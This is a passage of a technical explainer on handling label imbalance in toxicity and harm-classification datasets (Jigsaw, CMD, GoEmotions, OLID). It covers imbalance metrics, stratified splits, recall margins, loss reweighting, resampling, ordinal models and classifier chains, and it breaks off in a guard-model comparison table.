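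The last column gives a second kind of imbalance ratio, the number of comments without a label divided by the number with it. *Multi-Label Sampling based on Local Label Imbalance* (2020) distinguishes this ratio from the first. For threats it is 333 instead of 32, because even "toxic", the most common label, is on fewer than a tenth of the comments. The second ratio better describes the task of a threat classifier, which has to separate threats from all other comments. Anyone who publishes an imbalance ratio should state which kind it is.

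Counts for this dataset also differ between papers. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) reports 689 threats, apparently because it includes the competition's test comments.

### Rare labels that share texts with common ones

Imbalance ratios don't show whether a rare label usually appears alone or together with common labels. Charte, Rivera and colleagues (2018), in *Dealing with Difficult Minority Labels in Imbalanced Mutilabel Data Sets*, measure this with SCUMBLE, a loose acronym for "Score of Concurrence among Imbalanced Labels". They adapted it from the Atkinson index, which economists use to measure income inequality. The labels on a text take the place of people, and their imbalance ratios take the place of incomes:

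SCUMBLE of a text = 1 − (geometric mean of its labels' imbalance ratios / ordinary mean of the same ratios)

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, that of three numbers is the cube root, and so on. It equals the ordinary mean if all the numbers are the same and falls further below it as they spread out. These are the scores for some possible comments in Jigsaw's file:

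| Labels on the comment | Geometric mean | Ordinary mean | SCUMBLE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Toxic, insult | 1.39 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| Toxic, threat | 5.66 | 16.5 | 0.66 |
| All six | 4.77 | 9.54 | 0.50 |

A dataset's score is the average of its texts' scores. *Tackling Multilabel Imbalance through Label Decoupling and Data Resampling Hybridization* (2018) treats scores above 0.1 as high.

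The published formula multiplies the ratios of all the labels in the schema and sets absent ones to zero, so a text with only some of the labels would score 1. Charte and colleagues' description makes clear that only the labels on the text should count. The formula also gives no score to a text without labels. Counting such texts as 0 would make the score for Jigsaw's file about a tenth of the score for its labelled comments alone, so a cut-off of 0.1 means little without a rule for scoring them.

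Averaging the score over the texts with a given label gives a score for that label. Charte and colleagues call a rare label "difficult" if it mostly appears with common ones, because a classifier tends to favour the common labels. Resampling, such as duplicating texts with the rare label, also helps less because it duplicates the common labels too.

Labels can overlap almost completely. In the data behind *Detecting Harmful Online Conversational Content towards LGBTQIA+ Individuals* (2022), 27 of the 28 threats are also identity attacks and 25 are also insults. A classifier trained on these comments would have at most one example of a threat that isn't also an identity attack, so it might miss threats unrelated to identity, such as one made to a neighbour over a parking space.

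Results on Jigsaw's data suggest that a label can be hard to learn for reasons other than having few examples. Saeed, Shahzad and Kamiran, in *Overlapping Toxic Sentiment Classification using Deep Neural Architectures*, trained five neural networks on the data. The simplest never predicted the three rarest labels, "severe toxic", "identity hate" and "threat". The best found 46% of the threats but only 13% of the severely toxic comments, which are three times as common in the training file. Every severely toxic comment is also labelled toxic, and the two labels differ only in degree, which probably makes them hard to tell apart.

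### CMD's ratios and combinations

Cardinality is uninformative across CMD's four axes because every text has exactly four answers. It becomes informative when it counts only problems: bias, toxicity above none, and harm above low. By that count, CMD has about 0.98 labels per text, more than four times as many as Jigsaw's file.

An imbalance ratio works well if it compares answers on the same axis. Dividing the count of the most common answer by that of the rarest gives 2.5 for bias, 3.5 for sentiment, 4.5 for toxicity and 7.4 for harm. None of these ratios is extreme for safety data.

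The combinations of answers are much more uneven. Suppose the four axes were independent, so that a text's toxicity, for example, did not help predict its harm. The most common of the 54 combinations (no bias, no toxicity, negative sentiment and low harm) would have about 2,740 texts, and the rarest (bias, high toxicity, positive sentiment and high harm) would have about 10. The ratio between them is about 285, which is the product of the four separate ratios. Nineteen of the combinations would have fewer than 100 texts.

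The axes are not independent. Highly toxic texts, for example, are probably more harmful than average. Some combinations will therefore be larger than this estimate, and others will be smaller or empty. Tabulating the four columns together gives the true counts.

Texts with high harm but no toxicity, such as the advice to stop taking insulin, are worth checking. Going by the published counts, they could make up anywhere from none to all of the 1,915 high-harm texts. If they made up 2%, there would be 38 in the dataset and about 8 in a test set made from a fifth of it. A classifier that only detected toxic language could miss all 8 and still find 98% of the high-harm texts.

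### What a random split does to rare labels

The simplest way to make a test set is to draw a fifth of the texts at random. This works well enough for CMD's published levels. A random test set of 4,001 texts would have about 383 with high harm, usually between 350 and 416.

The rarer a label is, the more likely a random split is to leave it out of the test set. If the test set is 20% of the data, a label on ten texts has an 11% chance of being left out, and a label on five texts has a 33% chance. When that happens, the label's recall, the share of texts with that label that a classifier finds, is zero divided by zero. Sechidis, Tsoumakas and Vlahavas (2011) point out in *On the Stratification of Multi-Label Data* that this also leaves any average of recall across the labels undefined. They report that researchers usually avoid the problem by deleting the rare labels. In a safety dataset,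 those labels could include the gravest harms.

*Stratification* keeps the share of each class about the same in the training and test sets. With one label per text, dividing each class separately is easy. With several labels, dividing the threats and then the insults could put a comment that is both in both sets. One solution is to treat every combination of labels as its own class. This fails if most combinations occur only once, because a single text can't be split between the two sets.

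### Iterative stratification

Sechidis and colleagues' alternative, iterative stratification, deals with one label at a time, starting with the rarest:

1. Calculate how many texts, and how many examples of each label, each set should receive. These targets can be fractions.
2. Find the label with the fewest texts still to place.
3. Put each of its texts into the set that still needs the most examples of that label. If there is a tie, choose the set that needs more texts overall, then choose at random.
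4. After placing each text, subtract it from that set's targets for all of its labels and for the total.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no labelled texts remain, then use the unlabelled ones to even out the sizes.

Suppose ten comments include two threats, three insults and six toxic comments, and 70% should go to training. The training set should receive 1.4 threats, 2.1 insults and 4.2 toxic comments, and the test set 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8.

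| Comment | Labels | Label in step 2 | Training still needs | Test still needs | Goes to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | toxic, threat | threat | 1.4 | 0.6 | training |
| 2 | toxic, insult, threat | threat | 0.4 | 0.6 | test |
| 3 | toxic, insult | insult | 2.1 | −0.1 | training |
| 4 | toxic, insult | insult | 1.1 | −0.1 | training |
| 5 | toxic | toxic | 1.2 | 0.8 | training |
| 6 | toxic | toxic | 0.2 | 0.8 | test |
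| 7 | none | – | 3 texts | 1 text | training |
| 8 | none | – | 2 texts | 1 text | training |
| 9 | none | – | 1 text | 1 text | either, at random |
| 10 | none | – | – | – | the other set |

Comment 2 also counts towards the test set's insults, so comments 3 and 4 both go to training. The test set then has one threat, one insult and two toxic comments. A test set of three comments chosen at random would have no threats 47% of the time.

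The method assigns texts with the rarest label first because an uneven split is harder to correct when few texts carry the label. It still can't guarantee that every label appears on both sides of the split. With an 80/20 split, a label on only two texts would have targets of 1.6 and 0.4, and both texts would go to training.

Sechidis and colleagues compared the three methods on 13 datasets. They divided the smaller datasets into ten equal parts, or *folds*, and counted how often a fold had no example of a label. The table shows four of the results.

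| Dataset | Combinations per example | Random | By combination | Iterative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yeast genes | 0.08 | 1 of 140 | 0 | 0 |
| Enron emails | 0.44 | 95 of 530 | 88 | 47 |
| Corel5k images | 0.64 | 1,140 of 3,740 | 1,118 | 788 |
| ImageCLEF photos | 0.92 | 4 of 930 | 4 | 0 |

Iterative stratification was never worse than the other methods on this measure, although its folds were less equal in size. Splitting by label combination was little better than random splitting when most combinations were rare. But it preserved each label's share slightly better than the iterative method in three datasets that had few distinct combinations relative to the number of examples.

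CMD has at most 54 label combinations for 20,000 texts, or 0.003 per text, so splitting by combination is a good choice. This also keeps groups such as the non-toxic, high-harm texts in proportion across the splits, if they have enough texts to divide. Jigsaw's six labels allow only 64 combinations. *Toxic Comments Classification*, a personal project, split that data by combination after merging two combinations that occurred only once.

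For schemas with more labels, *A Network Perspective on Stratification of Multi-Label Data* (Szymański and Kajdanowicz, 2017) extends the iterative method to balance pairs of labels as well. In a dataset of songs labelled for emotion, the average fold lacked 29% of the label pairs with an ordinary split, 25% with the original iterative method and 16% with the extended one. The gain over the original method was smaller for the Enron emails, where the share of missing pairs fell from 60% to 58%. scikit-multilearn's guide *Multi-label data stratification* describes free software for this kind of splitting and warns that some published splits put as much as 70% of the examples of a label pair in the test set.

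CMD's split is unclear. Raza and colleagues list 1,999 texts for development (tuning a model) and 4,001 for testing, but elsewhere they describe a test set of 6,000, which is the sum of the two. Some of their scores may therefore come partly from texts used for tuning. Each of the 13 class counts for the 6,000 texts is also within one text of 30% of the full count. In a random split, the high-harm count alone would typically be off by about 19 texts. Either the researchers stratified the split very carefully, or they calculated these counts from the totals instead of counting the texts.

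### Keeping related texts together

Even a few copies of test texts in the training set can inflate a test score, even if the labels are balanced. If every text had one near-duplicate, a random 80/20 split would put a copy of about 80% of the test texts into training. Suppose a classifier detects 70% of new threats and all threats that have a copy in the training set. If 20% of the test threats have copies there, its measured recall will be 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%.

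Dataset makers can look for near-duplicates by lowercasing the text, removing punctuation and links, and comparing the remaining word sequences. CMD probably needs this check because its source corpus includes news feeds, which often repeat the same story. A text and its harmless rewrite should also stay in the same split.

Texts by the same author also need to stay in the same split, or a classifier can score well by recognising the author's style. The dataset's makers can group related texts and run iterative stratification on the groups, subtracting a whole group's label counts at each step. Labels will be spread less evenly across the splits, because groups vary in size.

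Some datasets can't be split well. In Waseem and Hovy's dataset, almost all the racist tweets came from a single account, so keeping each author's tweets together would put almost all of the racist ones on one side of the split. Dividing that account's tweets between the two sides would balance the label but wouldn't test whether a classifier can detect racism from anyone else. The only real solution is to collect tweets from more people.

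Researchers comparing classifiers also need to use the same split for all of them. Charte and colleagues recommend creating the split before running any method. Publishing the ID of every text in each set lets others repeat the comparison.

### How precisely a test set can measure recall

The margin of error for a recall score depends on the number of test texts with the label, not on the size of the whole test set. For m such texts and a recall of r, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(r(1 − r) / m). If a classifier finds 306 of CMD's expected 383 high-harm test texts, its recall is 80%, plus or minus 4 percentage points. The table applies this formula to other test sets, also at 80% recall.

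| Test texts | Number with the label | Margin of error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High harm in CMD's 6,000-text test set | 574 | ±3 |
| High harm in CMD's 4,001-text test set | 383 | ±4 |
| Threats in Jigsaw's competition test set | 211 | ±5 |
| Threats in a tenth of Jigsaw's training file | about 48 | ±11 |

With only about 48 threats to test on, two models could differ by several points purely by chance.

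*A Language-Agnostic Model for Semantic Source Code Labeling* (2019) uses a target of at least ten test examples per programming tag and describes this as sufficient. Ten may be enough for an average over thousands of tags, but it is far too few for a single important label. A classifier that finds eight of ten examples could have a true recall anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

Measuring recall on high harm to within 2 points would take about 1,540 of CMD's high-harm texts, leaving only 375 for training. *Cross-validation* avoids this trade-off by dividing the dataset into, say, five folds and training five models, each tested on the fold left out of its training. Every high-harm text is then tested once, which reduces the margin of error to about 2 points. However, the result is an average over five models, each trained on 80% of the data, so it only approximates the recall of the deployed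 model.

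## Training on skewed labels

Only 478 of the 159,571 comments in Jigsaw's Wikipedia training file are threats, so a classifier can reach a low training error without learning to recognise one. Developers can change how much each example counts during training, change the mix of examples, or train as usual and lower the score at which a comment is labelled a threat.

### Why cross-entropy neglects rare labels

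Most classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a measure of how far the predicted probabilities are from the labels. For a yes/no label such as "toxic", if the model gives a text probability p of being toxic, the loss for that text is −ln p when it is labelled toxic and −ln(1 − p) when it isn't. Training adjusts the model to reduce the sum of these losses.

Suppose a half-trained model gives every threat a probability of 10% and every other comment 1%:

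| Comments | Number | Loss for each | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threats | 478 | 2.30 | 1,101 |
| All others | 159,093 | 0.01 | 1,599 |

The easy comments account for 59% of the loss, even though the model is almost right about them and badly wrong about the threats. Lowering their predicted threat probability from 1% to zero would reduce the total loss more than recognising every threat.

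Models also learn from small batches of texts, and a rare label contributes to each update only in proportion to its share of the batch. Mohammad (2025), in *CoGate-LSTM*, calls this gradient dilution. Mohammad used batches of 64 comments on this dataset, and at that size more than 80% of random batches would contain no threats.

Sometimes a model ranks threats above other comments but gives them probabilities of only about 20%, so a 50% threshold misses them. Lowering the threshold fixes that, but it doesn't help if the model never learned what distinguishes a threat. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (Mor, 2025) shows mathematically how this failure to learn can happen in simple linear classifiers with many inputs. Noise from the common classes' examples overwhelms the part of the model that should recognise the rare class.

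### Class weights

The oldest remedy multiplies each text's loss by a weight that is larger for rare classes. A common formula is:

weight of a class = number of texts / (number of classes × number of texts in that class)

These are the weights for CMD's harm axis:

| Harm | Texts | Weight | Texts × weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 14,151 | 0.47 | 6,666 |
| Medium | 3,932 | 1.70 | 6,666 |
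| High | 1,915 | 3.48 | 6,666 |

Each level now has the same total weight. For a yes/no label, developers often leave the loss on negatives unchanged and multiply the loss on positives by the ratio of negatives to positives, which is 333 for Jigsaw's threat label.

Large weights also magnify labelling mistakes. If an annotator wrongly marks a harmless comment as a threat, that comment counts as much as 333 correctly labelled harmless ones. The weights are worth printing before training, because a formula can set some of them to zero. Mohammad's formula does this to positive examples of the most common label, "toxic", as noted in the paper, so those comments do nothing to teach the model that label.

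### What weights do to probabilities

A model trained with class weights does not output true probabilities. If the positives have a weight of w, the output that minimises the loss has w times the true odds. With a weight of nine, a true probability of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes an output of 50% (odds of 9 to 9).

| True risk | Output with positives weighted nine times |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 8% |
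| 10% | 50% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 99% |

The distortion is much greater with a weight of 333, which turns a 3% risk into 91%.

In *Fine-Grained Emotion Classification from Mobile App Reviews*, Motger, Catot and Oriol (2026) trained classifiers on sentences from app reviews with nine labels, the most common being joy (371 sentences) and the rarest fear (24). The sentences had 1.15 labels on average. After training with positive weights, the model assigned a probability of at least 50% to an average of 3.15 labels per sentence. Average precision, the share of predicted labels that were correct, fell from 0.41 to 0.24.

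If q is the weighted model's output, this formula recovers the true probability:

p = q / (q + w(1 − q))

For q = 50% and w = 9, the corrected probability is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4.5) = 10%. With several classes, the developer divides each probability by its class weight, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. If a model trained with the harm weights above outputs 30% low, 30% medium and 40% high, the corrected probabilities are 69%, 19% and 12%.

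The correction is exact only if training fully minimised the loss, which rarely happens in practice. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) therefore bases its correction on the model's outputs. It multiplies each class's probability by the class's real share and divides by the average probability the model gives that class. This raised the scores of existing image classifiers by 0.2 to 1.7 points.

A developer who only wants a yes/no decision doesn't need weights or corrections if the model already ranks texts well. The weighting formula keeps texts in the same order, so in theory, training with a weight of nine and flagging texts above 50% gives the same result as training without weights and flagging texts above 10%. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (Kumar, 2026) gives a theorem that connects the threshold to how bad each kind of mistake is. If a missed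 threat is nine times as bad as a false alarm, flagging every comment with a true risk of at least 10% leads to the least expected harm.

True probabilities still matter for other purposes, such as estimating how many threats a platform receives or telling a moderator how likely a comment is to be a threat. Weights may also help a model that has failed to learn the rare class, because they change what it learns as well as the size of its scores.

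### Focal loss

Class weights treat every text in a class alike. Focal loss instead reduces the weight of texts that the model already gets right:

focal loss = −(1 − pₜ)^γ × ln pₜ

Here, pₜ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, and γ controls how strongly the loss discounts easy texts. With γ = 0, the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the loss on a text whose correct answer has a probability of 0.99 is multiplied by 0.01² = 0.0001, and the loss on one at 0.6 is multiplied by 0.4² = 0.16. In the half-trained model above, the total loss on the other comments would fall from 1,599 to 0.16, while the loss on the threats would fall only from 1,101 to 892.

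*Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection* (Lin, Goyal and colleagues, 2017) introduced focal loss for finding objects in photographs, where a detector checks about 100,000 places in each image and almost all are background. In the paper's experiments, γ = 2 worked best, and adding class weights helped slightly.

Safety labels contain more mistakes than the background labels in object detection, which is a problem for focal loss. If annotators missed a threat and the model gives the text a 95% probability of being one, the text keeps about 90% (0.95²) of its cross-entropy loss, while most correctly labelled harmless texts contribute almost nothing. "Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection" notes that focal loss does the opposite of robust losses, which give outliers less weight.

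Focal loss also distorts probabilities. With γ = 2 and no class weights, a model that minimises the loss outputs about 31% when the true risk is 10%.

### Asymmetric loss

When texts can have several labels, most labels are absent from most texts. Focal loss reduces the weight of these easy negatives, but it also reduces the weight of the rare positives. A threat that the model correctly labels with 60% probability gets only 0.16 times its usual weight, even though the model has few threats to learn from.

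Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric Loss For Multi-Label Classification*, use separate settings for positives and negatives:

- loss if the label is present = −(1 − p)^γ₊ × ln p
- loss if the label is absent = −pₘ^γ₋ × ln(1 − pₘ), where pₘ is p − m, or 0 if p is below the margin m

With γ₊ = 0, positives keep their cross-entropy loss. With γ₋ = 2 and m = 0.2, a harmless comment has zero loss if the model gives it a 10% probability of being a threat. At 30%, pₘ is 0.1 and the loss is 0.001, compared with 0.36 under cross-entropy. A real threat at 30% still has a loss of 1.20.

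The margin also reduces the influence of examples labelled negative that the model scores as almost certainly positive. Ben-Baruch and colleagues suspect that many of these are labelling mistakes, since annotators often overlook one of several labels. The method should therefore be less sensitive than focal loss to threats that annotators missed. But it could also make the model's own mistakes harder to correct, such as a very high threat score for a harmless joke.

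On a large set of everyday photographs, the average precision score was 84.0% with cross-entropy, 85.1% with focal loss and 86.6% with asymmetric loss. With the settings in the example, a model would output about 46% for a true risk of 10%, so these outputs also need correcting before anyone uses them as probabilities.

### Logit adjustment

A classifier's raw scores, before it converts them into probabilities, are called logits. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of each class's share of the training data from that class's logit:

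adjusted logit = logit − τ × ln(class share)

With the usual strength of τ = 1, this is the same as dividing each probability by the class's share and rescaling. Suppose a model trained on CMD puts a text at 70% low, 10% medium and 20% high harm:

| Harm | Model's probability | Share of CMD | Probability ÷ share | Rescaled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 70% | 70.8% | 0.99 | 28% |
| Medium | 10% | 19.7% | 0.51 | 14% |
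| High | 20% | 9.6% | 2.09 | 58% |

The predicted level changes from low to high because this text is about twice as likely as the average one to have high harm. The adjusted figures are the probabilities that would apply if all three levels were equally common. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) explains that this adjustment minimises the balanced error rate, which weights every class equally however few examples it has.

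Adjusting a classifier's probabilities to give rare and common classes equal weight is often the wrong goal in safety work. With a yes/no label, the adjusted probability passes 50% whenever the original one exceeds the label's prevalence. For the threat label in Jigsaw's data, this means flagging every comment with more than a 0.3% chance of being a threat, and most of those flags would be false alarms. A developer who knows how harmful misses are relative to false alarms can choose a better threshold directly.

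The developer can also put the adjustment inside the loss, adding τ × ln(class share) to the logits during training and leaving it out afterwards. The model then has to learn higher scores for rare classes. *Balancing the Scales* (2025) notes that with τ = 1, this is the same as balanced softmax. In Mor's analysis, it helps rare classes.

The theory behind count-based adjustments assumes that each class's texts look the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this often fails for rare classes, because a few examples don't cover the class's full range. No adjustment based on counts can teach a model about kinds of threat that are missing from its training data.

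### Resampling and synthetic texts

A developer can repeat rare examples or remove common ones instead of changing the loss. This works well when each text has one label, but is awkward when texts have several, because repeating a high-harm text also repeats its other labels.

In CMD, it would take 12,236 extra copies of high-harm texts to match the number of low-harm texts. If 80% of the high-harm texts have negative sentiment, the copies would raise negative sentiment, already the most common, from 45% to 58% of texts. Removing low-harm texts instead could remove many of the rare positive texts. A high SCUMBLE score indicates a risk of this problem.

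If the model has a block of outputs for each axis, developers can set class weights separately for each one. A larger weight on high harm then leaves the loss for sentiment unchanged. For developers who resample, *Distribution-Balanced Loss for Multi-Label Classification in Long-Tailed Datasets* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proposes weights that account for labels that occur together.

Using two remedies at once can overcorrect. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) combined balanced sampling with logit adjustment on a set of small photographs. Compared with logit adjustment alone, the combination raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26% to 31%, but lowered it on the most common ones from 62% to 49% and overall from 47% to 45%.

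Writing new texts for rare labels adds more variety than copying existing ones. Motger and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to write reviews expressing the under-represented emotions, then added them only to the training data. Three of the researchers labelled 100 of these reviews without seeing the intended emotions, and their majority vote matched about 95% of the intended labels.

| Training data and loss | Average F1 over the nine labels |
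| --- | --- |
| Original sentences | 0.387 |
| At most 200 positives per emotion | 0.394 |
| At most 50 positives per emotion | 0.246 |
| Up to 50 synthetic reviews added per emotion | 0.541 |
| Up to 200 synthetic reviews added per emotion | 0.580 |
| Up to 100 synthetic reviews added per emotion, with positive weights | 0.591 |

The original model never predicted anger, fear or surprise. The best version reached F1 scores of 0.50 for anger, 0.41 for fear and 0.35 for surprise. Positive weights lowered performance when used alone but raised it slightly when combined with the synthetic reviews, perhaps because the weights were smaller once the rare emotions had more examples.

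These gains are probably somewhat inflated. Every run made three passes through its data, so the runs with extra reviews also had more training steps. The researchers also kept whichever pass scored best on the test sentences. The scores for fear and anger are imprecise because the whole dataset has only 24 fearful and 27 angry sentences. Still, a rise of about 0.2 is large, and people wrote and labelled all the test sentences.

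### The rebalanced GoEmotions data

Su, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Based on Data Balancing and Model Improvement for Multi-Label Sentiment Classification*, rebalanced GoEmotions on a much larger scale. They started with 207,814 labelled entries and drew on 20,000 texts written by a GPT-4 model, mostly to express rare emotions, and a pool of 700,000 tweets labelled by a model already trained on GoEmotions. They then limited the number of texts for each emotion, with higher limits for "annoyance" and "neutral", which left 223,391 examples.

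| Emotion | Before | After | In the test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 55,298 | 20,107 | 2,011 |
| Joy | 7,983 | 13,518 | 1,352 |
| Pride | 1,302 | 6,621 | 662 |
| Grief | 673 | 9,065 | 896 |

Su and colleagues reduced the ratio between the most common and rarest labels from 82 to about 3, but they also rebalanced the test set, because they combined the sources before splitting them. The test set contains more examples of grief than all of the original data. At most 673 of the 9,065 grief examples in the combined data are original, so over 90% of those in the test set are probably tweets or machine-written texts.

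A high score on this test set partly measures agreement with the model that labelled the tweets. The test is also easier than real data because the researchers kept only texts that the model labelled with at least 70% confidence. The human check on the machine-written texts is hard to trust because five annotators reportedly agreed on all 20,000.

Rebalancing a test set also inflates precision. Su and colleagues' model reached 93% precision and 85% recall for grief, which makes up 4% of the test set but 0.3% of the original data. If the model had the same recall and false positive rate on the original data, its precision would be about 52%.

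The split may also have put some comments in both the training and test sets. GoEmotions has only about 58,000 comments, so the 207,814 entries are probably individual annotators' ratings, with several for each comment. Splitting them without grouping by comment would cause this overlap.

The paper also reports that balancing the data by repeating examples, instead of adding new ones, raised average F1 from 0.164 to 0.201 on what it calls the GoEmotions test set. But it compares the 0.201 with another model's score on the rebalanced data, so it is unclear which test set the 0.201 comes from.

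The average F1 of the other model, a small version of RoBERTa, rose from 0.405 to 0.647 when a separate threshold for each emotion, tuned on other texts, replaced the 50% threshold. The scores come from the rebalanced test set, so they are weak evidence of performance on real comments, but the model and data were the same before and after the change. The 0.242 gain was far larger than the 0.037 gain from balancing.

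### Predicting ordered levels

A standard classifier treats "none", "mild" and "high" toxicity as unrelated classes. Suppose a text has high toxicity and two models each give "high" a probability of 20%. The first gives "mild" 70% and "none" 10%, while the second gives "none" 70% and "mild" 10%. Cross-entropy is 1.61 for both, although the first model is much closer to the truth.

An ordinal model instead answers two yes/no questions, "above none?" and "above mild?":

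| Level | Above none? | Above mild? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | no | no |
| Mild | yes | no |
| High | yes | yes |

The total loss is the sum of the losses on both questions. It is 1.71 for the first model above and 2.81 for the second, so the larger mistake has the higher loss. The developer calculates the probability of each level by subtraction. If a text has a 60% probability of being above none and a 20% probability of being above mild, it has a 40% probability of being none (100 − 60), a 40% probability of being mild (60 − 20) and a 20% probability of being high.

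Two independent outputs can contradict each other. A model might assign 40% to "above none" and 50% to "above mild", which would make the probability of mild −10%. There are several ways to prevent this.

A *cumulative-link model* gives each text a single score and places a cut-off between each pair of neighbouring levels. The further the score is above a cut-off, the more likely the text is to belong to a higher level than the one just below that cut-off. Suppose the levels are none, mild and high, the cut-offs are 0 and 2, and a text scores 1. The usual formula, 1 / (1 + e^−(score − cut-off)), gives a 73% chance that the text is above none and a 27% chance that it is above mild. The text is therefore 27% likely to be none, 46% mild and 27% high.

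*CORAL* (consistent rank logits) applies the same idea to neural networks. The network produces one score and adds a different constant for each boundary, and training minimizes the sum of the yes/no losses.

A single score can't describe every kind of uncertainty. An unfamiliar slang phrase might be either harmless or a serious threat, but with cut-offs of 0 and 2, a text that is equally likely to be none or high must be 46% likely to be mild. *CORN* (conditional ordinal regression for neural networks) avoids this by estimating the probability that a text is above none, then the probability that it is above mild if it is above none. Multiplying the two gives the probability that the text is high, so "above mild" can never be rated more likely than "above none". If the first probability is 60% and the second is 30%, the text is 18% likely to be high.

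CORN also makes the classes less skewed. In CMD, 13% of texts are labelled high toxicity, but the second question uses only the 7,959 texts labelled above none, and 33% of those are high. The number of high examples stays the same, so this reduces the imbalance without adding information.

Ordinal methods mainly reduce large mistakes, such as labelling high toxicity as none. They don't necessarily predict the exact level more often. Researchers developed CORAL largely for estimating people's ages from photographs, a task with dozens of levels, and ordinal methods offer less benefit with only three. The levels also have to form a real order. CMD's toxicity and harm levels do, but "neutral" sentiment may not belong between negative and positive if annotators used it for mixed or unclear texts.

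### Separate classifiers and classifier chains

The simplest way to predict several labels is *binary relevance*, which trains a separate yes/no classifier for each label. It doesn't account for connections between labels, so it can mark a comment as a threat but not as toxic.

A *classifier chain* puts the labels in order and gives each classifier the text together with the earlier labels. Suppose a comment is 60% likely to be toxic. If it is toxic, it is 80% likely to be an insult, and if it isn't, 2% likely:

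| Combination | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Toxic and an insult | 48% |
| Neither | 39% |
| Toxic only | 12% |
| Insult only | 1% |

Suppose a comment has a 60% chance of being toxic and, if it is toxic, an 80% chance of being an insult. The chance that it is both is 48%. If there is also a 1% chance that it is an insult but not toxic, the overall probability of an insult is 49%. With 50% thresholds, binary relevance, which decides each label separately, would label the comment "toxic only", a combination with a probability of just 12%. A classifier chain that decides on "toxic" first would then put "insult" at 80% and choose both labels, which is the most likely combination.

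A chain of classifiers is more useful if the developer needs the whole set of labels to be right. If each label is judged separately, "not an insult" is very slightly more likely to be right. A chain also passes mistakes along, because the later classifiers learn from true labels but then have to work with predicted ones. The order of the labels affects the results, so some developers train several chains in random orders and combine their predictions by voting.

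Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026), in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*, tested a similar arrangement on OLID. They trained three copies of BERT, one for each layer of the schema, and passed a tweet to the next copy only if the previous one labelled it "offensive" or "targeted". They compared this with a single BERT that had three sets of outputs.

| Question | Three models (F1) | One shared model (F1) |
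| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the tweet offensive? | 0.794 | 0.780 |
| Is the offence targeted? | 0.709 | 0.638 |
| Who is the target? | 0.590 | 0.583 |

Each score covers one question and uses only the tweets for which it was relevant. The only large gap is on the second question, which has the most skewed labels, with 7.5 targeted tweets for every untargeted one. The researchers trained each version only once for this comparison, and that question had 240 test tweets. In five other runs of the three-model version, its score had a standard deviation of 0.037, so chance could explain much of the gap. The three models needed three times as many parameters and took 1.7 times as long to run.

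Run in sequence, the three models got every answer right for 71.7% of tweets. Ren and colleagues attribute 19.6% of the errors to the first model, but the figure is probably 19.6% of all tweets, which would be about two-thirds of the errors. If it were 19.6% of the errors, the first model would have been wrong about fewer than 6% of tweets, which doesn't fit its F1 of about 0.77.

Motger and colleagues compared nine separate emotion classifiers with a single shared model. Without synthetic reviews, the separate classifiers did better with eight of the nine language models tested. With synthetic reviews, the best shared model scored 0.591 and the best set of separate classifiers scored 0.530. That comparison favours the shared models, because only they were kept from the training pass that scored best on the test sentences. Separate classifiers seem most useful when a shared model fails to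 learn the rare labels at all.

Letting labels influence each other can also make predictions worse. Kumar used language models that fill in masked words, and asked them which labels applied to a text. When one prompt contained every label, the first label in alphabetical order got a "yes" for 99.4% of GoEmotions texts. On a set of news articles, asking about each label separately raised average F1 from 0.11 to 0.38. Letting the model revise each answer in light of the others lowered F1 in every version Kumar tested.

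### Special losses and simple baselines

In recent comparisons on text, special loss functions gave small and inconsistent gains. The table combines results from Ren and colleagues for OLID and from Motger and colleagues for app reviews. The figures after ± are standard deviations, over three runs for OLID and ten test sets for the reviews. Focal loss includes class weights in both papers.

| Task | Plain cross-entropy | Weighted cross-entropy | Focal loss |
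| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offensive or not | 0.768 ± 0.013 | 0.774 ± 0.004 | 0.770 ± 0.004 |
| Targeted or not | 0.594 ± 0.024 | 0.606 ± 0.014 | 0.596 ± 0.004 |
| Type of target | 0.547 ± 0.013 | 0.559 ± 0.015 | 0.568 ± 0.003 |
| Emotions in reviews | 0.387 ± 0.032 | 0.303 ± 0.151 | 0.462 ± 0.021 |

Ren and colleagues pick a best loss function for each OLID question, but most of the differences are no larger than the variation between runs. The clearest gain is about 2 points, on the question about type of target. *MUTEX* (2026), a system that finds toxic phrases in Urdu, reports a similarly small gap, with an F1 of 60.0% for weighted cross-entropy and 59.4% for focal loss.

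Focal loss helped with the app reviews, but F1 over all the labelling decisions pooled together, which depends mostly on common emotions, fell from 0.697 to 0.553. The researchers used a 50% threshold throughout. Weights and focal loss both change how high the scores are, so the experiment partly measured how well each loss suited that threshold. Tuning the thresholds for every version, including the plain one, would have made the comparison fairer.

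Class weights can also fail to make a model predict a rare class. Munisamy and colleagues gave judgemental memes about four times the weight of non-sexist ones, but their model labelled no memes as judgemental in its first two passes through the data. The weights applied only to the 30% of the loss that didn't come from soft labels. The model also had no access to the images.

*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) compared two types of guard model, classifiers and language models that write the verdict as text. The second type also learns through cross-entropy, applied to the words of the verdict, so skewed labels can affect it in the same way. All the models in the table were trained on the same 127,465 examples. The scores are averages over three tasks: detecting harmful requests, harmful responses and refusals.

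| Model | Training | Average F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion parameters) | writes the verdict | 81.4 |
| | writes its reasoning, then the verdict | 81.4 |
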